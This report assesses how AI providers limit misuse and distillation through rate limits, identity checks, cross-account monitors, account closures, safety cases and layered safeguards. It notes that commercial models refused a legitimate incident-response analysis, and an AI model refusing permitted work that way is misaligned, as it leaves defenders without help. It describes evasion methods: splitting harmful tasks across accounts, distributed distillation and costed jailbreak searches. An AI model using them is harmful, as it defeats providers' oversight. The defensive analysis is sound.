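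Usage limits and identity checks are harder on small developers than on large companies. Someone who runs separate organisations for three clients can personally verify only one of them with OpenAI. If the check fails, OpenAI won't override the result by hand or explain the decision in more detail, though it may allow another attempt. If a new app on Anthropic's Start tier becomes popular and reaches its $500 monthly spending limit on the 10th, it stops working until the 1st of the next month unless the developer gets a higher limit. Large customers can negotiate their limits with an account team.

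Bans can be mistaken, and providers don't publish enough to show how often. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025 and overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3% of the number of appeals. Nearly all the bans may have been justified, but some wrongly banned users may not have appealed, and some valid appeals may have failed.

These burdens are easier to justify when a model has a dangerous ability that open-weight models lack. An identity check can keep that ability from some attackers only until open-weight models catch up, but honest customers still have to show their documents afterwards. A provider could therefore review its checks whenever a comparable open-weight model appears and drop those that no longer protect anything. It might still keep some to hinder distillation, since a rival can copy a model's ordinary skills as well as its dangerous ones.

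OpenAI's policies allow research, evaluation and benchmarking, but forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and getting round safeguards. This is a problem for independent researchers, because measuring how often jailbreaks transfer means sending a closed model hundreds or thousands of them, which looks like what the policies forbid. A researcher who does this without permission could lose their account, and the limit of one verification per person might prevent them from verifying another. Researchers who ask for permission depend on the company whose claims they want to check. An assessor should get written permission before starting, covering the number of queries and the accounts involved, and should report any test the provider refused to allow.

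## Detecting a campaign spread over many accounts

A provider that judges one account at a time can miss a very large campaign. The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February 2026 averaged about 670 exchanges each, and the users in the July 2026 campaign against OpenAI averaged about four requests each over its two peak days. Few per-account limits are low enough to restrict such use. An account on OpenAI's lowest paid tier can send GPT-6 Astra 670 requests in about eight seconds. If the July users all sent equal numbers of requests, OpenAI would have had to limit each user to one request a day to halve their traffic, which would also have kept honest customers from asking a follow-up question that day.

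An average can hide accounts with much heavier use. Anthropic says Moonshot made its 3.4 million exchanges through hundreds of accounts. If there were 500, they averaged 6,800 exchanges each, ten times the overall average. A usage limit might have slowed some of those accounts, but Anthropic says their variety made it harder to recognise them as one operation.

The best evidence is often what the accounts have in common. Anthropic describes a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Thousands of honest businesses might send something similar, but variations of this prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic also looks for heavy use concentrated in a few areas, repetitive structure, and subjects especially valuable for training a model.

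### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Cross-request detection began with work on image classifiers. To make a classifier mislabel a photo, an attacker often sends it hundreds of slightly altered copies and watches how the answers change. Any one copy can pass for an ordinary photo, but few honest users send so many nearly identical images.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector on this observation. It stores each user's recent queries for a limited time, or up to a limited number. When a new query arrives, the detector finds the *k* most similar stored queries and averages their distances from the new one. It flags the new query if the average is below a chosen threshold. Suppose *k* is 3 and the threshold is 0.5. If the three stored queries closest to a new photo are at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the average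 is 0.2 and the detector flags the photo. It would not flag a photo with an average distance of 1.6.

The 2019 detector compares a query only with the same user's earlier ones, so it has much less evidence when an attack moves between accounts. *Blacklight* (2020, published 2022) also reports that because measuring similarity took a lot of computation, the detector cleared its stored queries after each detection and caught only a small share of an attack's queries. A persistent attacker with several accounts could therefore continue.

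Blacklight computes short codes, called hashes, from each image and looks for earlier images with matching hashes. This takes much less work than measuring distances, so a provider can compare each query with everyone's earlier queries. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that Blacklight reduced the success rate of the best attacks of its time to as low as 0%. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reports that later work found attackers could evade detectors of this kind.

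These detectors can also flag honest customers. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of a fixed security camera, which repeatedly sends nearly identical images that a similarity detector may flag. Many language model customers have equally repetitive work, such as summarising 50,000 invoices with one prompt.

### When the pieces look harmless

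With language models, a group of requests can be harmful even if no single request is. Someone might split a forbidden task into parts that each look like routine programming, then put the answers together elsewhere. A safeguard classifier that processes one request at a time is never given the whole task.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) provides a way to test detection of such campaigns. Its attacker has a weak model that never refuses and a stronger one with safety training, roughly like someone who combines an open-weight model with a closed one. The defender sees only the requests that reach the stronger model. The test questions have to be too difficult for the weak model, and the strong model has to refuse them consistently when asked directly. Splitting the questions up gave the attacker more help than earlier methods did, and detectors that judged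 single prompts largely missed these attacks. Stateful defences, which keep a record of earlier requests, showed promise.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. Attackers used Claude Code against 30 targets and divided the work into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic recognised the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

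Brown and colleagues wanted to do this quickly enough to stop an attack in progress. Their monitor works in four steps:

1. A standard monitor gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. The system converts the request and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and adds it to the cluster of earlier requests it most resembles. If nothing is close enough, it starts a new cluster.
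3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious requests, whichever accounts they came from. The system adds up the highest scores and checks whether the total passes a threshold.
4. If it does, a second language model reads the related requests together and decides whether they form an attack.

Three requests that each score 0.4 might therefore trigger a review together, even if none would alone. Because the second model rarely runs, about 99% of requests take hardly any longer than with the standard monitor.

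At modest false-positive rates, the standard monitor caught nearly every attack that split a task within one conversation, but only about 20% of those spread across accounts. The new monitor caught the distributed attacks after about 30% fewer attacker steps. Brown and colleagues improved it further after two months of testing by people who knew exactly how it worked. They found that it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reuse variants of a jailbreak on different accounts. This could help a provider when many people use the same jailbreak but each sends only a few requests.

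The tests used simulated traffic with 10 or 100 honest conversations for each harmful one, a far higher share of attacks than a provider would normally see. The monitor's advantage shrank as honest traffic grew. Brown and colleagues also count an attack as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, which may help the provider work out where to look but doesn't close the other accounts.

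### When a rival's questions look ordinary

Distillation is harder to detect because its requests may contain no suspicious signs to combine across accounts. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) asked how much a provider could learn from the questions alone if payment details and network addresses didn't link the accounts.

The study inserted artificial campaigns into logs of real conversations with chatbots. Each campaign had 50 accounts, and each account sent about as many queries as a typical user. The detector looked for accounts whose topics departed from the usual mix in the same direction, then compared the most coordinated group with groups from past weeks. In a final test on 17 weeks not used to design it, the detector caught straightforward campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks and raised false alarms in about 2%. In tests on earlier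 weeks, monitors that judged each account separately caught almost none.

A provider can't expect those rates on its whole service. The 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test, but would make up only 0.05% of a service with 100,000 accounts. When the campaign's share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was reliable without raising too many false alarms. Khilar also used logs from consumer chats, not an API, and counted each internet address as one account.

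Honest accounts can also send similar queries, as when hundreds of students ask about the same homework or a company sends one template from several accounts. Khilar's detector can pick out a campaign only if the campaign is more distinctive than the most distinctive honest group that week. When honest groups ran a standard set of mathematics questions from 3 or 10 accounts, they set off one version of the detector in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as distillation did.

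This leads to a simple limit. Let *α* be the share of ordinary weeks in which the provider will tolerate a false alarm, and *π* the share of weeks in which some honest group behaves, statistically, just like the campaign. If that group's activity is independent of the rest of the week's traffic, then

chance of catching the campaign in a week ≤ *α* ÷ *π*

If the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks and such a group appears in 20% of weeks, the provider can detect the campaign in at most 5% of weeks. A better detector can't raise this limit without evidence from outside the queries. Campaigns that relay real customers' requests, as Anthropic says Moonshot's did, may be close to this case.

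If the difference between a campaign and ordinary traffic is small but real, the provider can still find the campaign by watching for longer. Under idealised assumptions, the average time needed is

weeks to detection ≈ ln(1 ÷ *α*) ÷ *D*

where *D* measures how much the weekly scores with the campaign differ from those without it. With *α* at 1%, a *D* of 2 gives 2.3 weeks and a *D* of 0.2 gives 23 weeks. A delay of 23 weeks would be nearly useless against a laboratory that wants answers from a new model, since open-weight models may have caught up by then.

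In Khilar's tests, campaigns that looked enough like ordinary traffic to escape every detector gave a small student model at most 42% of the improvement that an easily detected campaign did. A detector can therefore make even the campaigns it misses less useful. The tests used school mathematics and 3,000 queries per campaign, so the 42% figure may not apply to a laboratory that collects millions of coding sessions.

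Query monitoring worked better when the provider already knew some of the campaign's accounts. On the development data, one version of the detector flagged groups that consisted almost entirely of campaign accounts but contained only 12% to 31% of them, or about 6 to 15 of the 50. A related method that was given 30% of a campaign's accounts found 96% to 100% of all the campaign's accounts. That test assumed a known campaign size and used thresholds chosen with hindsight, so a provider would probably do worse. Still, the result suggests that it makes sense to find the first accounts through payments or network addresses and then look for others that ask similar questions.

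Providers also have to keep recalibrating their thresholds. Khilar set thresholds once, using early weeks, and they gave false alarms in 12% of later ordinary weeks instead of the intended 1%. The weeks used for calibration should be free of known campaigns, because detection fell sharply when they included them.

### Why most alarms can be false

A detector with excellent error rates can still be wrong most of the time if attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of a million requests are hostile, and a detector catches 95% of hostile requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It flags 95 of the hostile requests and about 1,000 of the 999,900 honest ones. The chance that a flagged request is hostile is

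95 ÷ (95 + 1,000) ≈ 8.7%

so more than nine alarms in ten are false. The table shows how this changes with the number of attacks.

| Hostile requests per million | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |

The last row is close to the 1-in-100 mix in the tests by Brown and colleagues. A detector that looks very precise in such a test could overwhelm a provider's investigators with false alarms on live traffic. An assessor should therefore ask for the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic and the estimated share of hostile requests, rather than rely on precision in a test.

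If 100 of every million requests are hostile, perfect detection would raise the number of true alarms only from 95 to 100. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would reduce false alarms from 1,000 to 100, so nearly half of all alarms would be true.

### What several flags can prove

Several flags on one account are much stronger evidence than one, if the detector's mistakes are independent. Suppose each of a million accounts sends two requests, and 100 of the accounts are hostile and send only hostile requests. The same detector flags both requests from about 90 of the hostile accounts (0.95 × 0.95 × 100). An honest account has a one in a million chance of two false flags (0.001 × 0.001), so the detector flags both requests from about one honest account. About 99% of the accounts with two flags are therefore hostile, whereas only 8.7% of single flags in the earlier example were correct.

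But real false positives tend to cluster in the same accounts. A biology classifier will repeatedly flag a hospital laboratory that asks about dangerous microbes all day, for the same reason each time. Suppose that one honest account in 500 does unusual work of this sort and has half its requests flagged, while the other honest accounts have none flagged. The average false-positive rate is still 0.1%, but about 2,000 honest accounts do unusual work, and a quarter of them, about 500, get two flags. With only 90 hostile accounts at two flags, the hostile share of that group falls from 99% to about 15%.

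Requiring a third flag doesn't help much in this example. It leaves about 86 hostile accounts and 250 honest ones, so only a quarter are hostile. The investigators need a different kind of evidence, such as an explanation from the customer or a payment card shared with accounts already known to be hostile.

Honest customers who send many requests will collect some false flags, so the provider also has to compare the number of flags with the number of requests. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an honest customer would average two flags in 2,000 requests, but two flags in four requests would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

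By the same arithmetic, a provider can detect a campaign more easily by counting flags across a group of accounts. Among 16,000 honest requests, a detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate should raise about 16 flags. If a group of accounts sends 16,000 requests and even a poor detector flags 10% of them, the total is 1,600 flags, 100 times as many as expected. The total can be this high even if no account has more than one flag. However, investigators must have a reason other than the flags to group the accounts, such as a common sign-up pattern. If they group accounts because they were flagged, the total will look suspicious even if the accounts are unrelated.

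### The July campaign against OpenAI

OpenAI's account of the July campaign gives the clearest public timeline of a detection. Johnson reports that the company saw low activity on 1 July, which grew gradually until it peaked on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July the number of suspicious users had risen from 4,000 to 15,000, and OpenAI said it had "fully disrupted" the operation.

The response therefore took between three days and four weeks, depending on when OpenAI recognized the campaign. OpenAI dates the earliest *observed* activity to the first week of July, but investigators may have found those requests in the logs only after they knew what to look for. An assessor measuring how quickly a provider responds needs the date of the first alert as well as the date of the first hostile request.

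The peak of 16,000 requests is well below the 59,000 answers from which researchers selected 1,000 good training examples. OpenAI may therefore have stopped the campaign before it yielded much, but the company has not published a total for the month or said how many requests succeeded.

OpenAI fixed the flaw in how it handled encrypted reasoning, closed the accounts, tightened its sign-up and infrastructure controls, and expanded its network monitoring. Outside researchers reported a similar flaw in August, after the campaign was disrupted, so closing the accounts may have stopped the campaign before OpenAI fixed the flaw it exploited.

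OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but says it doesn't know whether all the activity was connected. Johnson notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to give more information, citing security. The timeline matters more than the attribution for judging query limits, because a provider can close a group of accounts that behave alike without knowing who runs them.

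### How quickly accounts close

The July campaign was one of several unauthorised distillation campaigns that OpenAI says it has found in 2026, and the company says it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week (webindia123, *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation*, 2026). The pace increased significantly over the summer, which could mean more attacks, better detection or both.

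*大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that OpenAI closes whole networks of connected accounts at once. The aim is to make distillers collect less, pay more and work more slowly. This works well against campaigns in which each account does very little, because one exposed account can lead to the rest. However, honest people who share an office network or a reseller with an attacker risk losing their accounts too. If 1% of 10,000 closures in a week were mistakes, 100 customers would wrongly lose access. OpenAI has not published its actual error rate.

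Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation, some less than two hours after they began an attack, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning also get stricter usage limits. The company reports a false-positive rate of under 0.1%, but this covers only requests its classifiers block, so it doesn't show how often Anthropic bans an honest customer's account.

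The speed of closure and the rate limit work together, because

answers per account = answers an hour × hours before closure

An account at the standard limit for Anthropic's Start tier can get 100 answers a minute from the Fable models, or 12,000 in two hours, if each answer is 1,000 tokens long. A laboratory that lost each account after two hours would need about 1,100 accounts to collect 13 million answers. If it kept each account to the 860 queries a day that Alibaba's accounts allegedly averaged at their peak, it would get only about 72 answers from each and need about 180,000 accounts. Closing accounts quickly is therefore most effective against campaigns that use each account lightly, but those accounts are also the hardest to recognise as part of a campaign within two hours, because they have made so few requests.

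Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, attackers replaced them within hours. The number of accounts a provider closes is therefore a poor measure of its success against attackers. Ten thousand closures a week could mean that attackers are running out of accounts or that they can easily buy 10,000 more. An assessor would learn more from how many answers each account obtained before it was closed and whether replacement accounts are getting more expensive.

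Closing accounts can stop people who can't replace them. *TrailBlazer*, a paper on attacks against language models, reports that account restrictions ended its experiments.

Providers also lose money by enforcing their rules. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $10 million. The company acknowledges that doing nothing would be easier, since distillers are paying customers. The lost revenue gives an assessor good reason to check that a provider acts on the campaigns it detects.

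### What one company cannot see

An attacker can spread a campaign over several companies as well as many accounts. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the campaigns in the US agencies' September advisory involved Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. If an attacker divided a campaign equally among four companies, each company's logs would contain only a quarter of the requests, perhaps too few to tell the campaign from ordinary traffic.

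Companies can make up for some of this by exchanging indicators, such as network addresses or patterns of behaviour linked to an attack. OpenAI says it shares indicators with other model providers, and it passed information about the July campaign to the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. In some cases it disclosed in February, partners had seen the same actors and behaviour on their own services, which strengthened its attributions.

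Useful leads can also come from companies that don't sell AI models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams. OpenAI began its investigation after a lead from WhatsApp. To a model provider, such a scam can look like requests for translations and friendly messages, but a messaging service may see the victims' side of it.

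Sharing indicators also spreads mistakes. If one company wrongly connects a university's network address with a campaign and three others act on the warning, researchers there could lose access to four models at once. Each company should therefore check its own logs before acting on an indicator, and the sender should say how confident it is and withdraw indicators that turn out to be wrong. Sharing customers' prompts would allow much better comparisons than sharing addresses, but it would expose confidential work to a provider's competitors.

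Some gaps would remain even if every provider cooperated. Attackers can prepare on open-weight models that no company monitors, and a reseller may be the only one who knows which customer sent each request. Anthropic has urged other developers, platforms and companies that host models to build similar defences, because distillers can otherwise switch to a less protected model. When one provider reports a sharp fall in attacks, an assessor should ask whether others saw a rise at the same time.

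## Combining the estimates and testing the claim

A provider that has estimated query counts, transfer rates and detection rates still has to show that these estimates together support its claim. Engineers in other fields do this with a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, follows a UK defence standard in defining a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The argument can rest on the model's lack of a dangerous ability, but if the model has one, the argument must rest on the safeguards.

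### From testers' hours to an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for an imaginary developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer claims that, with its safeguards in place, the model does not raise the expected harm above a threshold set in advance.

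Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a person would need to ask. Testers then try to get useful answers, and the developer records how many requests each tester has gotten the model to fulfill after a given number of hours.

In the main test, the developer leaves testers' accounts open, because closing them would leave testers less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results more erratic. It tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds the time needed to replace it to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account, and experts adjust that figure for illegal methods the team can't use. For example, if a tester fulfils 20 requests in 30 hours and would have lost five accounts that each take eight hours to replace, the adjusted time is 30 + (5 × 8) = 70 hours.

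The developer then estimates how far this delay would set back a real attempt:

chance of success after (*r* ÷ *Q* + *E*) days with safeguards = chance of success after (*r* ÷ *Q*) days without them

Here *r* is the number of requests the novice has fulfilled, *Q* is the number they would make each day without safeguards, and *E* is the number of days they spend getting past the safeguards. With invented figures of 100 requests, five a day and 40 days of evasion, a novice needs 60 days instead of 20 to get all the requests fulfilled. If half of novices would persist for 20 days but only a tenth for 60, the safeguards stop four-fifths of those who would otherwise have succeeded in getting them fulfilled.

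The developer calculates the yearly risk by multiplying the expected number of attempts by the average chance of success and the damage a success would cause. It then subtracts the risk that would exist without the model.

The argument also has to cover what happens if the safeguards fail after release. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, because a novice's project takes weeks or months. A developer that notices the problem and either fixes it or restricts access within a month would therefore act in time. One month is an arbitrary choice, and it would be far too long for harm that someone could cause in a few days.

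### Where the argument rests on judgement

The testers' hours are measured, but much of the rest is expert opinion, including how many people will try, how long they will persist, how much damage they would do and whether the test requests are representative. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and admit that some of its assumptions are false. They argue that a developer can choose cautious values, but warn that too much caution would produce false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

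The method is weakest where a handful of answers is enough to cause serious harm, because that leaves little time to respond. It is also hard to apply to a field with many routes to harm, because no set of test requests can cover them all. And it deals only with novices. A criminal group could hire people who are better than the testers, and a rival laboratory isn't trying to get harmful answers.

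Even so, the structure is useful because an assessor can see which estimate to challenge. If the conclusion depends on the claim that few people would persist for 60 days, more testing of the safeguards won't show whether that claim is true.

### A jailbreak search, worked through

For query limits, the assessor needs a similar calculation in queries and accounts. All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose an attacker would need 100,000 queries to find a universal jailbreak by searching only on the closed model. Preparing on a surrogate model first cuts the number sent to the closed model to 10%, or 10,000. Safeguards flag half of those, and the provider closes each account after 10 flags, so the attacker uses up 500 accounts. The accounts cost $10,000 at $20 each, and the queries add $100 at one cent each.

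As a formula, this is

cost = *N* × *s* × (*q* + *f* × *a* ÷ *k*)

where *N* is the length of the direct search, *s* is the share left after preparation, *q* is the price of a query, *f* is the share of queries flagged, *a* is the price of an account and *k* is the number of flags that closes one.

The criminal group with $50,000 could afford the $10,100 total, but the lone user with $500 could not. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

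| Input | Main estimate | Value that helps the attacker | Total | Value that helps the provider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 100,000 queries | 20,000 | $2,020 | 500,000 | $50,500 |
| Share left after preparation | 10% | 0.3% | $303 | 100% | $101,000 |
| Share of queries flagged | 50% | 5% | $1,100 | 100% | $20,100 |
| Flags before closure | 10 | 20 | $5,100 | 5 | $20,100 |
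| Price of an account | $20 | $1 | $600 | $500 | $250,100 |
| Price of a query | 1 cent | 0.1 cents | $10,010 | 10 cents | $11,000 |

The price of a query has little effect on the total, but each of the other inputs changes it almost in proportion. The result therefore depends most on the inputs the assessor knows least about, which here are the price of an account and the share of the search that remains after preparation. The 0.3% is roughly what a 1% transfer rate would imply for a search of this length.

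The inputs that matter also depend on the attacker. For the lone user, only better preparation changes the conclusion. The criminal group can no longer afford the search if preparation doesn't help, if accounts cost $500, or, by a narrow margin, if the direct search takes 500,000 queries. Halving the number of flags that closes an account changes neither conclusion, though it is probably the easiest setting for a provider to change.

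Several inputs can be wrong at once. If preparation cuts the search to 0.3% of its original size and accounts cost $1 each, the attack costs $18. If preparation doesn't help and accounts cost $500 each, it costs about $2.5 million. A provider that publishes only the $10,100 estimate leaves out this range, which is most of what an assessor needs to know.

The attacker's cost per use also depends on how long the jailbreak lasts. If the attacker uses it 100 times a day, the search costs about $3.40 per use when the provider takes 30 days to notice and fix the jailbreak, and $101 per use when the provider takes one day. In this example, the faster response raises the cost per use as much as making the search 30 times more expensive would.

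### The same sum for distillation and extraction

For distillation, the share left after preparation is close to 100%, because the answers have to come from the closed model. But the share of queries flagged can be tiny. Suppose a laboratory wants a million answers and safeguards flag 0.1% of its requests. If each account is closed after 10 flags, the 1,000 flags close 100 accounts, which cost $2,000 at $20 each. The queries cost $10,000, so they are now the larger expense. Closing accounts after five flags would add only $2,000.

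Cross-request detection could change this result. If the provider recognises the campaign and closes each account after 100 answers, the laboratory needs 10,000 accounts, at a cost of $200,000. The assessor should therefore replace the number of flags before closure with the number of answers each account yields before closure.

Partial success is also more valuable in distillation than in a jailbreak search. A laboratory that loses its accounts halfway keeps half a million answers, whereas a jailbreak search that the provider stops halfway may have produced nothing. For distillation, it would therefore be more useful to estimate how many answers a laboratory could collect in the months before they lose their value than to report one probability that the attack succeeds.

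With parameter extraction, closure rules may not matter at all if the API returns exact scores. The lender's model described earlier needed only 21.

Extracting hidden reasoning is more like a jailbreak search that the attacker has to repeat for every example. In the earlier example of collecting 59,000 pieces of reasoning, about 50,000 attempts would fail with OpenAI's original safeguards and about 6.5 million with the updated ones. If the provider flags every failure and closes accounts after 10 flags, and each account costs $20, the attacker would lose $100,000 in accounts with the original safeguards and $13 million with the updated ones. This is the clearest case of better safeguards and account closures strengthening each other, unless the attacker finds one reliable method.

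### Whether several safeguards fail together

The share of attacks that gets through depends on several safeguards at once, and providers often hope one will catch what another misses. Luo and Han (2026) tested this in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* with 19 attacks and 15 defences. Some defences screened the user's prompt, some reworded or added to it, and some screened the finished answer.

Luo and Han first ran the attacks on six undefended models, using 100 harmful requests. They gave similar attacks the same number of queries per request, from 5 to 80 depending on the kind, and chose five attacks to represent the rest. They discarded defences that made the models' ordinary answers much worse and tested the others against the five attacks. They then combined the best defences from each stage. The table shows the three combinations they recommend.

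| Combination | Average cut in attack success | Change in answer quality | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three stages | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 seconds |
| Prompt and answer screening | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 seconds |
| Two small prompt filters | 86.7% | −9.6% | None |

No single defence cut attack success by more than 80%, so combining them helped. The combinations also cut attack success by 84.8% to 100% on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. But the two larger combinations wrongly refused 7% to 8% of 250 harmless prompts written to look dangerous, while the two small filters refused only three (1.2%).

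The figures also allow a rough check on whether the stages fail independently. In the second combination, prompt screening alone cut success by 82.3% and answer screening alone by 83.7%. If their failures were independent, 0.177 × 0.163, or 2.9%, of the original success would remain. Nearly twice as much, 5.4%, actually remained. These are averages over different attacks and models, so the comparison can't show why the two stages missed some of the same attempts.

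Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, set out the general rule. If two safeguards miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the same attacks, the share that gets past both is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. Two safeguards that each miss 10% let through 1% together if their failures are independent. With a correlation of 0.5, they let through 5.5%.

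One study tested seven safeguards on Vicuna, a small chatbot from 2023, using an automated attack that adapted to each one. A classifier provided nearly all the protection. It let through 3% of attempts on its own, compared with 2.3% for all seven safeguards together. Without the classifier, the other six together let through 57%. The predicted figure was 47%, based on the share of requests on which all six had failed when tested individually. The study also tested four pairs of safeguards, and none did better than the stronger safeguard in the pair did alone.

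The safeguards tended to fail together, partly because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. These differences in difficulty accounted for most of the overlap on Vicuna and about a third on a model with stronger safety training, so the overlap doesn't necessarily mean the safeguards shared a design flaw. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) points out that Eckhardt and Lee had already shown that such differences are enough to make independently developed systems fail on the same cases.

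The classifier's 3% also depended on the attack. It let through 19% against a different automated attack with about a thirtieth of the search budget. Luo and Han could have missed an effect like this because they chose their five attacks on undefended models and did not include conversations. Their results are good evidence for using several safeguards, but not for the exact protection a provider would get against people who study its system.

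### What a fair test requires

A fair test has to run on the whole system as customers use it. The provider should choose the settings beforehand and use them for every measurement. If it measured jailbreaks at a strict setting and false positives at a lenient one, both figures would look good but wouldn't describe the system it sells.

The provider should apply the same account-closure rules to testers as to outside users. It can either close the testers' accounts or add the cost of replacing them, as in the safety case. Cross-request detection should also run on the test accounts, since it may close accounts that were not individually flagged. Because providers may treat flagged accounts more strictly, testers should start with new accounts and record when their treatment changes.

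The testers must adapt to what they see and have a reason to succeed. Clymer and colleagues recommend hiring people with a record of getting past safeguards, paying them a bonus for success and replacing those who do much worse than the other testers. Testers should not own shares in the company, because a successful attack could delay a release. They should also have everything a real attacker would have, including other AI models, a cash budget and any jailbreaks already in circulation.

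In the safety case, the developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak could use it on every test request before the next update, while a real novice would have time for only a few. During the test, Clymer and colleagues therefore also update the safeguards after every three fulfilled requests. The developer should not otherwise train its safeguards on the testers' prompts, because the safeguards may then learn to stop only those testers.

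The report should state the budget in queries, accounts, money and hours, and give the success rate at several budgets. It should count refusals and blocked answers as queries, as He and colleagues did.

A report should give false positive rates beside the success rates, measured on ordinary traffic as well as on borderline prompts. Adding up results from separate tests of each safeguard can underestimate how often customers' harmless prompts are refused. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on 100 harmless prompts. When they tested each safeguard alone, 60 of the prompts were refused by at least one. When they ran all seven together, the system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. These prompts resembled harmful ones, and the model refused 8 of them even without safeguards, so ordinary customers would see fewer refusals.

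### Signs of a weak claim

Some problems are visible without running any tests. An assessor should be suspicious if a provider does any of the following:

- It gives a success rate without a query budget, or states the budget for one account only.
- It multiplies the failure rates of separate safeguards to get a figure for the whole system.
- It tests only published jailbreaks, or only one kind of attack.
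- It reports how many attacks it blocked, but not how many of those would have worked. One safeguard tested by Alotaibi and Ahmed blocked 64% of the attack prompts on one model and made almost no difference, because nearly all of the blocked prompts would have failed anyway.
- It measures false positives only on the kind of traffic it used to set the threshold. Another of their results concerns a detector set to block 1% of general instructions, which blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in a safety benchmark.
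- It doesn't say what result would make it withdraw the claim.

None of these proves that the limits are poor, since a small company may have good safeguards but no money for a thorough test. In that case, the assessor should treat the protection as unknown rather than use the provider's own estimate.

### When an open-weight model can do the task

An attacker has no reason to spend more on a closed model than the cheapest adequate substitute costs. If an open-weight model can do the same harmful task after $2,000 of setup, raising the price of accounts might increase the cost of jailbreaking the closed model from $10,100 to $250,100 without preventing any harm. The substitute can also be another closed model. Timm and colleagues found that the cost of a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between leading models.

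The safety case allows for this, because it subtracts the risk that would exist without the provider's model. As open-weight models improve, that risk rises and the provider's contribution shrinks, even if its safeguards don't change. A provider could therefore accurately report a low contribution to risk while its limits stop hardly anyone. It is also uncomfortable for several companies to each excuse weak safeguards by pointing to the others. An assessor should ask for the risk with and without the limits, so that the effect of substitutes is visible.

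Safeguards on closed models can also lead honest users to switch to open ones. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes a case from July 2026, when an autonomous agent broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company's response team wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models it tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines.

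The case shows that an open-weight model was good enough for one demanding security task, though a defensive one. It also shows that a false-positive rate can miss how much harm refusals do, since a few during an emergency may do more harm than thousands on an ordinary day. Hugging Face recommended keeping providers' safeguards and having a vetted open-weight model ready for work that hosted models reject.

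When open-weight models can do only part of a task, usage limits on the closed model still protect the rest. Similarly, a rival can distill an open-weight model without anyone's permission, so the limits protect only the closed model's remaining lead over open-weight models.

### Anthropic's pause on new releases

In an essay of 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

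The release pause was separate from the training delay that Amodei announced in the same essay. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and that no particular incident prompted the delay. The release pause is more relevant here because it concerns the filters that outside users would face.

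Anthropic already had rate limits, identity checks and a system for closing accounts. It apparently did not think these could make up for classifiers below its standard, at least for more capable models. That is consistent with the worked example, in which reducing the share of flagged queries from 50% to 5% cut the attacker's bill by almost 90%. The pause also follows the safety case's rule that a developer should not release a model whose estimated risk is above the threshold.

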